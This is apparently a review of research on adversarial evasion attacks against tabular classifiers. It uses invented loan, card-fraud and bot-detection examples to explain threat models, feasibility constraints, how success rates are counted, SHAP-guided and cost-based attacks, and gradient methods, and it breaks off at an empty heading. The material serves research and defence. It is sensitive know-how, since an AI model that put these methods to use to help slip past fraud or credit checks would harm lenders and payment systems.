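# Adversarial attacks on tabular data, and how explanation-guided attacks compare

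## Tabular data, attacks on classifiers and explanations of their decisions

A tabular classifier is a machine learning model that reads one row of a table and assigns it to a class. The row may describe a loan application, a card payment, a patient's test results or a network connection, with one column for each feature. An evasion attack changes a row after the model has been trained, so that the model gives a wrong output or one the attacker wants. Researchers call the altered row an adversarial example. Some attackers use the model's internals to decide what to change, and others use trial and error. Others use explanations from methods such as SHAP and LIME, which show the features that drive a decision.

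Most research on evasion concerns images, and the tabular work is scattered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) identifies 53 papers that introduce attacks on tabular models, spread over 46 venues. The earliest dates from 2018 and targets network intrusion detection. The review treats the attack in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) as the first not tied to one application. *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to the early 2000s, to attacks on intrusion and malware detectors that made a malicious input resemble a harmless one.

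### A loan application as a row

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and one application gives the following row (all numbers are invented).

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount | 12,000 |
| Term | 24 months |
| Instalment | 500 a month (amount / term, ignoring interest) |
| Age | 41 |
| Employment type | fixed-term contract |
| Income | 31,000 a year |

The model outputs a score of 0.40. The bank approves scores of 0.5 and above, so it refuses the loan. Ballet and colleagues motivate their attack with much the same situation, in which a customer whom the model would reject enters false information to get the loan.

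In an image, every feature is a pixel with the same range and meaning, and an attacker can alter any pixel alone. Almost none of this is true of the loan row. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) lists the differences. Tables mix categories, ordered values and real numbers, their columns have different ranges, and values are often missing. Employment type is a category, with no value halfway between a fixed-term contract and a permanent one. The amount runs to tens of thousands, while the term runs to a few dozen. The attacker cannot change some features, such as age in this example; Mathov and colleagues also list height, credit history and residential address. Features also depend on one another. If the applicant lowers the amount to 11,400 but leaves the instalment at 500, the row is inconsistent, because 11,400 over 24 months comes to 475.

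Ballet and colleagues point out that people can't quickly check an altered row in a table by eye, and that judging it takes someone who knows the field. By contrast, most people can tell whether an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

A row of data is also only a description of a real object. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the problem space, which contains the real objects, from the feature space, which contains the rows of numbers. A function called the feature mapping turns each object into a row. For the loan, the object is an application backed by a contract, payslips and account records. It is easy to turn the application into a row, but it may be impossible to turn a changed row back into an application. An attacker may find that the same row with an income of 34,000 gets the loan,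 but have no real or plausible application that produces that row. A second job would raise the income, but it might also change the employment type. The paper calls such additional changes side-effect features, and they can move the score in either direction.

The same authors prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack exists in the feature space under that space's constraints. The reverse does not hold, so a successful attack on rows of numbers doesn't prove that anyone could carry it out with real applications. Much of the literature tests attacks only on the rows.

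### What counts as an evasion attack

Write x for the original row, f for the model's decision and d for the change. The attacker looks for a d that meets three conditions:

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), x + d ∈ A, c(x, x + d) ≤ B

Here A is the set of allowed rows, c is the cost of the change and B is the attacker's budget. For a category, "x + d" means that one value replaces another. In the loan case, A contains only rows in which age is still 41, the term is a possible term and the instalment matches the amount. Enforcing these rules is not yet routine. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 study, still lists mutability, type, range and cross-feature rules that future evaluations should enforce.

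Published definitions vary slightly. Ballet and colleagues drop the budget and look for the smallest allowed change that flips the decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues require that the new decision differ from the row's true label rather than from the model's earlier decision. The two conditions are the same for rows that the model originally classified correctly.

The cost c is where tables cause the most trouble. Work on images usually measures it with a distance norm, and three norms are common:

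- L0 is the number of features that change.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(d₁² + d₂² + …).
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

The table compares three changes to the loan row. The first lowers the amount to 11,400 and the instalment to 475. The second extends the term to 30 months, which lowers the instalment to 400. The third makes the fixed-term contract permanent. A model usually receives a category as one-hot columns, one per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies, so the third change turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. The table gives the distances in raw units and after scaling each numerical column to run from 0 to 1, assuming that amounts span 50,000, terms 60 months and instalments 2,000.

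| Change | L0 (features) | L2, raw | L-infinity, raw | L2, scaled | L-infinity, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller loan | 2 | 600.5 | 600 | 0.017 | 0.0125 |
| Longer term | 2 | 100.2 | 100 | 0.112 | 0.1 |
| Permanent contract | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

In raw units, the new contract is by far the smallest change and the smaller loan is the largest. Scaling reverses the order completely. Neither order is closely related to how hard the changes are for the applicant.

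Scaling is still standard practice. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five attacks on eleven datasets, scales numerical columns to the range 0 to 1 and one-hot encodes the categories. In its version of Adult, a census dataset, eight categorical features become 99 columns. With a budget of 0.1 under L-infinity, a method that respects the encoding can never switch a category, because any switch changes a column by 1. With a budget of 1, it can switch every category but also move every number across its whole range. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes the same dilemma for L2, where an attack must either nearly forbid changes to categories or permit far too much change elsewhere.

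Mathov and colleagues prefer L0 because a count of changed features does not depend on their scales. But the count does not reflect what a change means. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. L0 is 1, the smallest possible for any change, but the applicant is now a worse risk whom a lender would rightly refuse.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring a change by its cost to the attacker, in money if possible, instead of by similarity. Their example is a fraudulent payment of $200 sent from an Android phone. It is unclear whether switching to an iPhone would be "imperceptible", but the switch certainly has a cost. A cost function can handle any type of feature, and it can assign a higher cost to raising a value than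 to lowering it, which no norm can do. They also define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, since a successful fraud of $2,000 is worth more than one of $200.

Kireev and colleagues go further and do not require the altered row to keep its true class. They count any change as a threat if it is feasible, within budget and serves the attacker. This is sensible for fraud, where the payment stays fraudulent whatever its amount, but seems too broad for loans. An applicant who gets a permanent job and then the loan has not fooled anybody, yet their row is identical to that of an applicant who falsely enters "permanent" on the form.

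### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants (goal), knows (knowledge) and can change (capability). *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) organises its analysis under these headings, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, still uses them.

**What the attacker wants.** An untargeted attack tries to cause any error, while a targeted attack tries to cause one chosen output. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. Of the 61 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues catalogued, 38 are only untargeted, 14 are only targeted, and 9 come in both forms. When there are only two classes, the two goals are the same for any single row. If the bank can only approve or refuse, changing a refusal means getting an approval.

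The attacker may also care how far the score moves. Biggio and colleagues observe that a row that barely crosses the boundary is easy to stop, because the defender can shift the threshold slightly. For example, an altered application with a score of 0.51 fails if the bank raises its threshold to 0.52. Their attacker therefore moves the score as far as the budget allows.

**What the attacker knows.** A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit rows, one per query, and see the model's output for each. The output may be a score, such as 0.40, or only a label, such as "refuse". Scores help the attacker much more, because they show whether a change that left the label the same still moved the score toward the label the attacker wants. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between these two. In the catalogue of Dyrmishi and colleagues,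 32 attacks are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but He and colleagues test only these, reasoning that they show the worst case.

Papers apply the labels "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. The grey-box attacker of Biggio et al. knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker of Gressel et al. knows the mean value of each feature in the training data but nothing about the learning algorithm. Both they and Dyrmishi et al. class this attack as grey-box, while He et al. list it among the black-box methods. Gressel et al. concede that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" needs some idea of which features the model uses. When two papers report success rates for "black-box" attacks, it is worth checking what each attacker knew or had access to.

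An attacker who has no access to the model can train a substitute, called a surrogate. In Biggio and colleagues' procedure, the attacker collects rows similar to the training data, queries the target for their labels where possible, and trains the surrogate on these rows. The attacker then builds the altered row against the surrogate and submits it to the target. When a row built against one model also succeeds against another, this is called transfer.

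**What the attacker can change.** The attacker here alters only the row to be classified, not the training data. Biggio and colleagues distinguish limited from unlimited changes, and changes to the input from changes to the feature vector. They also consider whether the attacker can change each feature independently. The loan applicant can choose the amount and the term freely, can change the instalment only by changing those two, and cannot change age. An insider who edits rows in the bank's database would have far more freedom, so we can infer little about the applicant from results for the insider.

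### Gradients and explanations

To alter a row efficiently, an attacker needs to know which features matter to the classifier's decision. Attack methods differ mainly in the quantity they use to identify these features.

A *gradient* lists, for each feature, how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient for instalment is −0.0004, cutting the instalment by 100 would raise the score by about 0.04, provided the slope stayed constant. In a linear model the slope is constant, and the gradient is the list of the model's weights, which is the same for every row. Gradients are not meaningful for unordered categories, and Mathov and colleagues call the derivative with respect to such a category "arbitrary at best".

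*SHAP* takes the score that a row has received and divides it among the features. It starts from the model's average score, say 0.55, and reveals the features of the loan row one at a time, filling in those not yet revealed with values from other applications. Each revelation moves the average score a little. The size of the move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders (720 for six features; in practice software usually approximates). The result is one signed number per feature, and the numbers add up to the gap between the average score and this row's score. For the loan row they might look like this:

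| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Instalment | −0.09 |
| Income | −0.08 |
| Amount | −0.05 |
| Employment type | +0.04 |
| Age | +0.02 |
| Term | +0.01 |
| Sum | −0.15 |

Added together, these numbers take the score from 0.55 to 0.40. They are attributions, which explain the score the row already has, whereas a gradient predicts the effect of a small change. The instalment counts most against this applicant, but the applicant cannot set it directly, and the −0.09 does not show what it should be instead. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of attacks that copy a model, makes the general point that SHAP measures how much each feature matters but does not give a value to try next.

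*LIME* produces a similar list in a different way. It generates many variants of the row, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original row. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the original model behaves near this one application and may be quite wrong for another.

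*Global importance* ranks features over a whole dataset instead. Gressel and colleagues try several ways to compute it. Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much the model's performance drops. Gini impurity and information gain measure how well a feature splits the data into groups of a single class, and an attacker can compute them from labelled data without access to the target. However, the ranking is the same for every applicant, so age could rank near the top across all of a bank's customers and still contribute only 0.02 to this decision.

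A *counterfactual explanation* is a nearby row that would have received a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan with an amount of 10,800 and an instalment of 450. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual contains actual values. Searching for one closely resembles searching for an evasion attack, including the rules about what may change. Mathov and colleagues cite two counterfactual methods that keep immutable features fixed and respect the structure of the data. Both are meant to help people, such as customers who want to improve a credit score, but an attacker could use the same mathematics.

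An explanation-guided attack is an evasion attack that uses attributions, global importance or counterfactuals to choose what to change. Attacks that falsify explanations are a separate subject. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests one in which a model that decides by gender is built so that SHAP and LIME attribute its decisions to a decoy feature.

How useful an explanation is to an attacker depends on where it comes from. A white-box attacker can compute it on the target itself, as in the attack on image classifiers in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026). Without access to the model, the attacker can explain a surrogate, which requires no queries to the bank, but the explanation may not hold for the target. The attacker can also explain the target by querying it, since SHAP and LIME can work from outputs alone, but one row may take hundreds or thousands of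 queries, which a lender would probably notice. Finally, the provider may supply the explanation along with the decision. The experiments in *Cutpurse* include this case: an existing attack called Autolycus receives a SHAP or LIME explanation with its queries and uses the ranking of features to choose which ones to perturb next. Autolycus is designed to copy the model rather than evade it, but an applicant who wants a different decision could use the same ranking.

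## When an altered row counts as a valid and successful attack

An altered row that changes the model's decision is of no use to the attacker if nobody could submit it. Researchers therefore restrict the allowed rows with three types of rule. Suppose an attack on the loan application returns a row that the model approves: amount 11,400, term 24.6 months, instalment 500, age 29, income 31,000, and an employment type encoded as half fixed-term and half permanent. This row breaks all three types of rule:

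- A mutability constraint states which features the attacker cannot change. The applicant is 41 and cannot become 29.
- A structural constraint limits one feature to a type, a range or a list of categories. A term is a whole number of months, and a contract is either fixed-term or permanent.
- An inter-feature constraint ties features together. An amount of 11,400 over 24.6 months gives an instalment of about 463, not 500.

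Software can enforce mutability and structural constraints one column at a time, for example by blocking changes to age, rounding the term and keeping only one contract category. Inter-feature constraints are harder to enforce because correcting one feature can make another invalid. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 38 apply structural constraints, 33 apply mutability constraints and 28 apply inter-feature constraints, but only 13 apply all three.

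An altered row can be invalid even when each value is possible on its own. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) tested image attacks on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the record of an 80-year-old man with no prior offences, one of these attacks, DeepFool, changed his age to 18, his prior offences to 38 and his race from Caucasian to Native American. It left his age category at "Greater than 45", which contradicts his new age. The model's prediction changed from medium-low to high risk, and a check of ranges alone would pass the row.

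On the Adult census dataset, DeepFool changed race in 10% of rows, sex in 5% and marital status in 17% when it attacked a neural network. Three other attacks changed none of these features. He et al. explain that those attacks could not switch a one-hot category, and their design would not protect an immutable feature stored as a number, such as age.

Which features count as immutable depends on both the data and the attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues include features that are impractical for an attacker to change. He and colleagues treat marital status as immutable, although it can change. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change 28 of 33 features in a dataset of home-loan applications, but only three in a dataset of payments (card type, email domain and device type). The loan attacker has much more freedom, which alone makes the two success rates hard to compare.

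### Where the rules come from

In the review, 19 studies explicitly enforce constraints between features. Fourteen use rules that people wrote from knowledge of the field, and five extract rules from the data, including one that combines both methods. A rule-mining program searches for statements that hold for all or nearly all training rows. In loan data, it might find that the amount equals the instalment times the term, which is true by definition. It might also find that nobody on a fixed-term contract has a loan term above 36 months, which could be the bank's policy or an accident of the sample.

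A rule based on an accidental pattern in the data forbids rows that a real applicant could submit, so the measured success of the attack is too low. If an expert forgets a rule, impossible rows count as valid and the measured success is too high. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise write that explicit enforcement gives strong guarantees only if the rules are sound and complete.

Thirteen studies enforce the constraints implicitly, and at least four of these also use explicit rules. The implicit method is usually to train a generative model on real rows and rely on it to produce similar ones. This is a weak safeguard. The review cites work by Stoian and colleagues in which up to 99% of generated rows broke the constraints.

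Sometimes the attacker knows that a feature depends on others but does not know the formula. For this case, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024; journal version January 2026), train a regression model on unaltered rows to predict the dependent feature from the rest. When the attack changes a row, they replace the dependent value with the model's prediction. They do this for four features in a dataset of intensive-care patients, including two that belong to a clinical score whose inputs are partly missing from the table.

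The result is approximate. On the loan row, such a model might predict an instalment of 478 where the contract requires 475, so an exact formula is better wherever one exists. The method also assumes that the dependent features do not depend on one another.

### How a change to one payment spreads

A fraud model also uses features computed from many rows, such as the number of payments made with a card in the last 24 hours. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on such models at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They used about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, and about 250 computed features that experts had designed for a production system.

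In the simplest example, a card has 1,200 of spending in the last hour, including the current payment of 100. If the fraudster cuts the payment to 50, the hourly sum falls to 1,150. Any feature calculated from the changed values also changes, such as a score that compares the payment with the card's usual amounts. If the fraudster delays the payment, the one-hour window covers a different set of payments. If the fraudster switches to a new card, the count of payments on the card goes back to 1.

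An attack that edits the computed features directly may produce a row that no set of real payments could give. Suppose it raises the 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12. To produce that count, the fraudster would have to move seven other payments into the window, and each move would change the features of still more payments.

Melo and colleagues therefore let the attack change only the raw fields, then update the features computed from them. They update sums exactly, by subtraction. When the attack delays a payment, recomputing every window is slow, so they estimate the effect. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large online shop in a month, they look up the average value for the new hour. For small groups, they train regression models on payments shifted by one minute to one week. They discard the computed features that these models predict badly, which does not significantly reduce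 the fraud classifier's performance.

The loan row has the same structure on a smaller scale. If the attack changes only the amount and the term, and software computes the instalment from them, the inter-feature constraint holds automatically.

### Counting successes

Suppose a test set has 1,000 rows and the model classifies 900 of them correctly. The attack finds a misclassified version of 720 of these, and in 540 cases the altered row satisfies every constraint. Three measures follow:

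- Raw success is 720 / 900 = 80%. It ignores the constraints.
- The valid success rate is 540 / 900 = 60%.
- Robust accuracy is 360 / 1,000 = 36%. The 360 rows are the 180 that the attack never flipped and the 180 that it flipped only with invalid rows.

Valid success and robust accuracy do not add up to 100%, because they have different denominators. The link between them is

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − valid success rate) = 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36,

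where clean accuracy is the share of rows that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only if the attack starts solely from correctly classified rows.

The same experiment supports several other headlines:

| What the paper reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rows after the attack, out of all rows, no validity check | (100 + 720) / 1,000 | 82% |
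| Flipped rows, out of correctly classified rows | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| Valid rows, out of flipped rows | 540 / 720 | 75% |
| Wrong rows after the attack, out of all rows, valid only | (100 + 540) / 1,000 | 64% |
| Valid flipped rows, out of correctly classified rows | 540 / 900 | 60% |
| Valid flipped rows, out of all rows | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |

An 82% success rate alone doesn't show that the model had already misclassified 100 of the rows before the attack.

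Published definitions do not always make clear which rows the success rate is measured over. Kireev and colleagues describe theirs as a share of the correctly classified rows, but their formula, as written, divides by all test rows. Their results fit the description. On the payments data, success approaches 100% against a neural network with a test accuracy of only 77%, which would be impossible if the denominator were all rows.

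He and colleagues attack every row, including those the model already misclassified, and define the success rate as the share of altered rows that the model misclassifies. Strangely, the success rate of PGD, a standard gradient attack, is within three points of the model's clean accuracy in all fifteen pairings of model and dataset. On Adult, for example, PGD has a success rate of 84.95% against logistic regression, whose clean accuracy is 85.26%.

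PGD's success rate was about 97% on a breast cancer dataset and about 75% on a diabetes dataset, probably because the attack reversed nearly every decision. If so, rows that the model had misclassified counted as failures, since reversing a wrong decision makes it right when there are only two classes. The success rate then could not exceed the model's accuracy, so the two rates would mostly reflect how accurate the models were and be weak evidence of which were easier to attack.

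An attack built on a surrogate can accurately be given very different success rates, depending on which model it must fool and which rows are in the denominator. Itzhakev and colleagues attacked models that detect hateful Twitter users, using 182 test rows drawn from those that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly. When the attack chose features at random, it fooled the surrogate on 98.9% of the rows, or 180. Of those 180, 25 (13.9%) also fooled a gradient boosting target, which is 13.7% of the full 182.

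In the intensive-care data, their filtering kept only 69% of the test rows. They then balanced the two classes, although fewer than 10% of the patients died. These steps are a fair way to isolate the effect of the attack, but readers can't convert the resulting success rate into a robust accuracy for ordinary patients without knowing how well the attack works on each class and on the excluded rows.

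### The case for measuring imperceptibility

An attack on an image normally has to escape the human eye, and many authors carry this requirement over to tables. The review counts 34 studies that use a distance norm as part of the attack's objective. He and colleagues argue that a distance alone cannot capture what makes an altered row noticeable, and they propose seven properties. Three of them (immutability, feasible values and feature interdependency) match the constraints above, and the authors check them by inspecting examples. The other four are numbers:

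- Sparsity is the count of changed features.
- Proximity is the distance between the original and altered rows, in L2 or L-infinity, for example.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ), where x′ is the altered row and V is the covariance matrix of the data.
- Sensitivity divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results.

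Deviation accounts for which features normally move together. Larger loans usually have larger instalments, so an attack that raises both gets a low score, while one that raises the amount and cuts the instalment gets a high score. However, the formula compares the altered row with the original row, not with the bulk of the data. The same change gets the same score whether it is made to a row at the edge of the data or one at the centre, although only one of them may end up as an outlier.

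Suppose the standard deviations are 8,000 for the amount, 300 for the instalment and 12 months for the term. Lowering the amount by 600 and the instalment by 25 then gives a sensitivity of 0.075 + 0.083 = 0.16. Extending the term by six months and lowering the instalment by 100 gives 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. Making the contract permanent gives 0, because sensitivity covers only numerical features.

He et al. applied these measures to five attacks on five datasets. Two, FGSM and PGD, could move each feature by at most 0.3 after scaling. The other three, C&W, DeepFool and LowProFool, searched for the smallest change that would flip the decision. None was sparse on purely numerical data. On the breast cancer dataset, every attack changed more than 29 of the 30 features on average. The three attacks that searched for the smallest change generally produced rows closer to the original, and C&W's were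 usually the closest when the target was logistic regression or a neural network.

LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues designed to make imperceptible changes to tabular data, did worse than expected. On the diabetes dataset, its mean L2 distance against logistic regression was 0.75, compared with 0.19 for C&W. In two sample cases, it raised the patient's glucose from below 90 to 199, just short of the 200 that indicates diabetes. A doctor would notice this change and might think the model was right to change its answer.

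C&W's good scores may be misleading because the averages include every row an attack produces, whether or not it fools the model. An attack that often fails and barely changes the rows it fails on will look subtle. Against a linear support vector classifier on Adult, C&W had a mean L2 distance of 0.0006 but succeeded on only 15% of rows. He and colleagues excluded results like this by requiring a 30% success rate. C&W passed that threshold against the neural network on Adult, but its 45% success rate was roughly half of FGSM's. Its lower mean distance, 0.19 against FGSM's 0.57, may therefore partly reflect its failures. Kireev and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging cost over successful rows only, but an attack that succeeds only on rows near the decision boundary will then appear to have a low cost.

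### Cost and gain instead of similarity

Kireev and colleagues reject imperceptibility as a requirement for tables and replace the distance limit with two objectives built on the attacker's cost and gain. The cost-bounded attacker looks for a feasible row x′ that the model misclassifies and whose cost is within a budget:

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The utility-bounded attacker looks for a feasible misclassified row that leaves a profit of at least τ, where g is the gain from a successful attack:

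g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the gain from a row stays the same whatever the attacker changes, the condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, which gives each row its own budget. An attacker who only wants to break even (τ = 0) can spend up to $200 on a fraud worth $200 and up to $2,000 on one worth $2,000, whereas a single distance limit would be the same for both.

To find such rows, the authors treat the problem as a search through a graph. Each node is a feasible row, and an edge joins two rows that differ in exactly one feature. The length of the edge is the cost of that change. Numerical features take values on a grid, since otherwise there would be infinitely many nodes. The attacker needs the model's score for any row but not its parameters. From the current row, the algorithm, called Universal Greedy, scores every affordable single change by

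(gain in the model's score) / (cost of the change)

and takes the best one. It repeats this until the decision flips or nothing affordable is left.

For example, suppose a blocked payment has a legitimacy score of 0.40 and needs more than 0.50 to be approved. The numbers here are invented, and the effects of the changes are assumed to add up. A new email domain would raise the score by 0.06 for $20, or 0.0030 per dollar. A different card type would raise it by 0.11 for $60, or about 0.0018 per dollar. The algorithm changes the email domain first and reaches 0.46, then changes the card type and reaches 0.57 at a total cost of $80. Changing only the card type would have been enough, for $60. With a budget of $70, the algorithm would therefore fail even though a successful attack exists.

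Such mistakes were usually small in practice. The median Universal Greedy attack cost no more than the cheapest successful row, found by exhaustive search. The mean was 1.8 times as high, and a few attacks cost over 100 times as much as necessary. Keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step, instead of one, changed the success rate by less than a percentage point.

The experiments used the payments and home-loan data and a dataset of Twitter accounts belonging to people or bots. The table shows the success of Universal Greedy on two of these datasets, averaged over three models: logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data.

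| Limit on the attacker | Payments | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower budget ($10 for payments, $1,000 for bots) | 45% | 80% |
| Higher budget ($30 for payments, $10,000 for bots) | 57% | 85% |
| Must at least break even | 56% | 22% |
| None | 68% | 87% |

The Twitter column is the best evidence for counting the attacker's gains. With no limit, the attack flips the classification of 87% of accounts, which makes these models almost defenceless by the usual measure. But only 22% of accounts can be flipped without a loss to the attacker, so most of the attacks would not be worth making.

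Against TabNet on the payments data, Universal Greedy also succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD adapted for the paper to handle costs and categorical features. The paper acknowledges that the comparison cannot be fully fair, because earlier attacks were not built for this objective. The average successful attack on this model earned $125. On the home-loan data, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this depends heavily on how much a successful applicant is assumed to gain.

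In the home-loan experiments, Kireev and colleagues also used adversarial training, a defence that trains models on attacked rows. For some settings, training against a cost-bounded attacker increased the profit of a utility-bounded one, so a defender who assumes the wrong attacker can end up worse off. On the Twitter data, they found that no elaborate defence was needed, because a model that used none of the features the attacker could change had an accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 77.5% for the full model.

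The method cannot change the amount, term or instalment in data such as the loan row. This is a serious gap, because the applicant could easily ask for a smaller loan. Each edge in the graph changes one feature, and every node must be a feasible row. If only one of these three features changes, the instalment no longer matches the amount and term, so the new row is not in the graph. Kireev and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out features with mutual dependencies. Searching over the raw fields and computing the rest, as Melo and colleagues do, would solve it.

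Melo and colleagues also measure attacks by cost, and their study shows how much depends on the price list. They interviewed fraud experts and set the following costs, on a scale where the largest possible attack costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details kept | 33 |
| Entirely new card | 49 |

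A simple random search succeeded on about 20% of frauds at low spending limits and about 80% at high ones. Success rose most when the limit became high enough for the fraudster to change cards. If the experts had set the price of a stolen card at 10, the same model would have looked far weaker at a limit of 30. The paper describes its values as well motivated but illustrative.

A second set of models, trained on attacked payments, performed 4% to 7% worse on ordinary payments, measured where at most 1% of legitimate payments raise an alert. Without this training, moderate attacks cut performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left the original model doing no better than guessing.

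The disagreement over imperceptibility is largely about whether anyone inspects the row. If a loan officer reads each application, an odd combination of income and contract can get it rejected, so the attacker has good reason to keep the row ordinary. If a model alone decides on a payment, looking ordinary to a person does little to help the attacker. Kireev and colleagues allow for inspection by subtracting the expected loss from being caught from the attacker's gain. This sensibly combines the two views, but estimating the chance of being caught requires some measure of how unusual the row looks.

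### Checking the row against its new class

Itzhakev and colleagues offer such a measure. They keep the requirement that an altered row should escape detection, but test it with anomaly detectors instead of distances. Their main idea is to compare the row with others in the class that the model now assigns to it. If a few small changes turn a refused loan application into an approved one, it still looks like a typical refused application, so it does not stand out among all applications, but it may look very odd among approved ones.

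Each class has its own detector, trained on untouched rows, and each altered row is tested with the detector for its predicted class. Two kinds of detector are used. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags rows that only a few splits separate from the rest. It works well for distant outliers but is expected to miss some subtle inconsistencies. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns how features normally combine by compressing and reconstructing rows. It flags a row if the reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average for the class. The isolation forest is set to the same false alarm rate as the autoencoder so that the two are comparable.

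A separate test compares an altered row's SHAP values with those of untouched training rows in its new class. The row fails if any feature's SHAP value is below the lowest or above the highest recorded for that feature in those rows. For example, suppose the instalment's SHAP value for approved loans has always been between −0.06 and +0.10. An altered application that is approved with a SHAP value of −0.09 for the instalment fails, even if the instalment itself is an ordinary number. The test is meant to catch altered rows that stay close to real data but get their decision for unusual reasons.

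The SHAP test is strict because a row fails if even one feature does, so unaltered rows can fail too. If a class has 400 training rows, a new row of the same kind has about a 2 in 401 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on a given feature. Across the Twitter dataset's 115 features, that averages more than half a feature per row. The real figure may be lower, because many features never affect a given model. Still, the share of altered rows that fail means little unless we also know the share of unaltered rows that fail.

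The study compares two kinds of attack on four tree-based models. Query attacks, which start from a heavily changed row and move it back toward the original, fooled the target model on 98% to 100% of rows in the Twitter and intensive-care datasets. Attacks built on a surrogate model sent only one query per row but were much less reliable. On the Twitter data, their overall success rate against the gradient boosting model was 13.7% with randomly chosen features and between 44% and 86% with features chosen by SHAP importance.

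These differences also affect the detection tests, which include only the rows that fooled the target. Against a LightGBM model on the Twitter data, the random version succeeded on only 14 of 182 rows (7.7%), so detecting one row more or fewer would change its detection rate by about seven percentage points. An attack may also appear harder to detect because it succeeded only on rows that needed little change. A defender would want to know what share of all attempted attacks both fool the model and pass the detector, which is a valid success rate with the detector as an added constraint.

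### What published attacks check

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers, collected in February and March 2025, and checked each for eight practical conditions. They counted a condition as considered if a paper built it into the attack or tested it.

| Condition | Papers that consider it |
|---|---|
| Efficacy: does the attack cause errors? | 53 |
| Feasibility: does the row obey the constraints? | 44 |
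| Dataset suitability: do the data suit the claimed threat? | 30 |
| Defence awareness: does the attack face a defended model? | 19 |
| Efficiency: how much time or how many queries does it need? | 18 |
| Transferability: does the row fool another model? | 15 |
| Plausibility: does the row look realistic to an expert? | 11 |
| Semantic preservation: does the row keep its true class? | 6 |

The feasibility figure overstates how thoroughly papers enforce feasibility, because a paper counts even if it enforces only value ranges. Only 13 of the 44 apply all three types of constraint. The semantic preservation figure is low partly because some authors assume that small changes keep the true class, and partly because Kireev and colleagues reject the condition on principle.

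Of the 61 attacks, 58 target classifiers, and 40 of the papers deal with only two classes. Nearly all the papers measure success by the model's errors. The review highlights one exception, a credit-scoring attack measured by how much money the bank lost.

The review also sorts the attacks by method: 19 use gradients, 23 work without them, 15 train a generator or similar model, and 6 are hybrids. These counts add up to 63, not 61, and the review's tables list 60 attacks. Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks are therefore about equally common, but the counts are too inconsistent for exact percentages. Public code exists for 21 of the 61 attacks, so other researchers cannot easily rerun most of the experiments with stricter constraints or a different denominator.

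## Attacks that follow the model's gradient

An attacker who knows a neural network's parameters can calculate which small change to a row would move the score most. Gradient attacks repeat this calculation and move the row a little each time, until the decision flips or the budget runs out. Most of them derive from projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image research with this update rule:

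x_{k+1} = P(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

Here x_k is the row after k steps, and L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. PGD uses only the sign of each number in the gradient ∇L, so it moves every feature up or down by the same step size α. If a step takes a feature further from its original value than the budget ε, the projection P moves it back to the limit. PGD starts from a random point within ε of the original row. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original row, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller ones.

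### One step on the loan row

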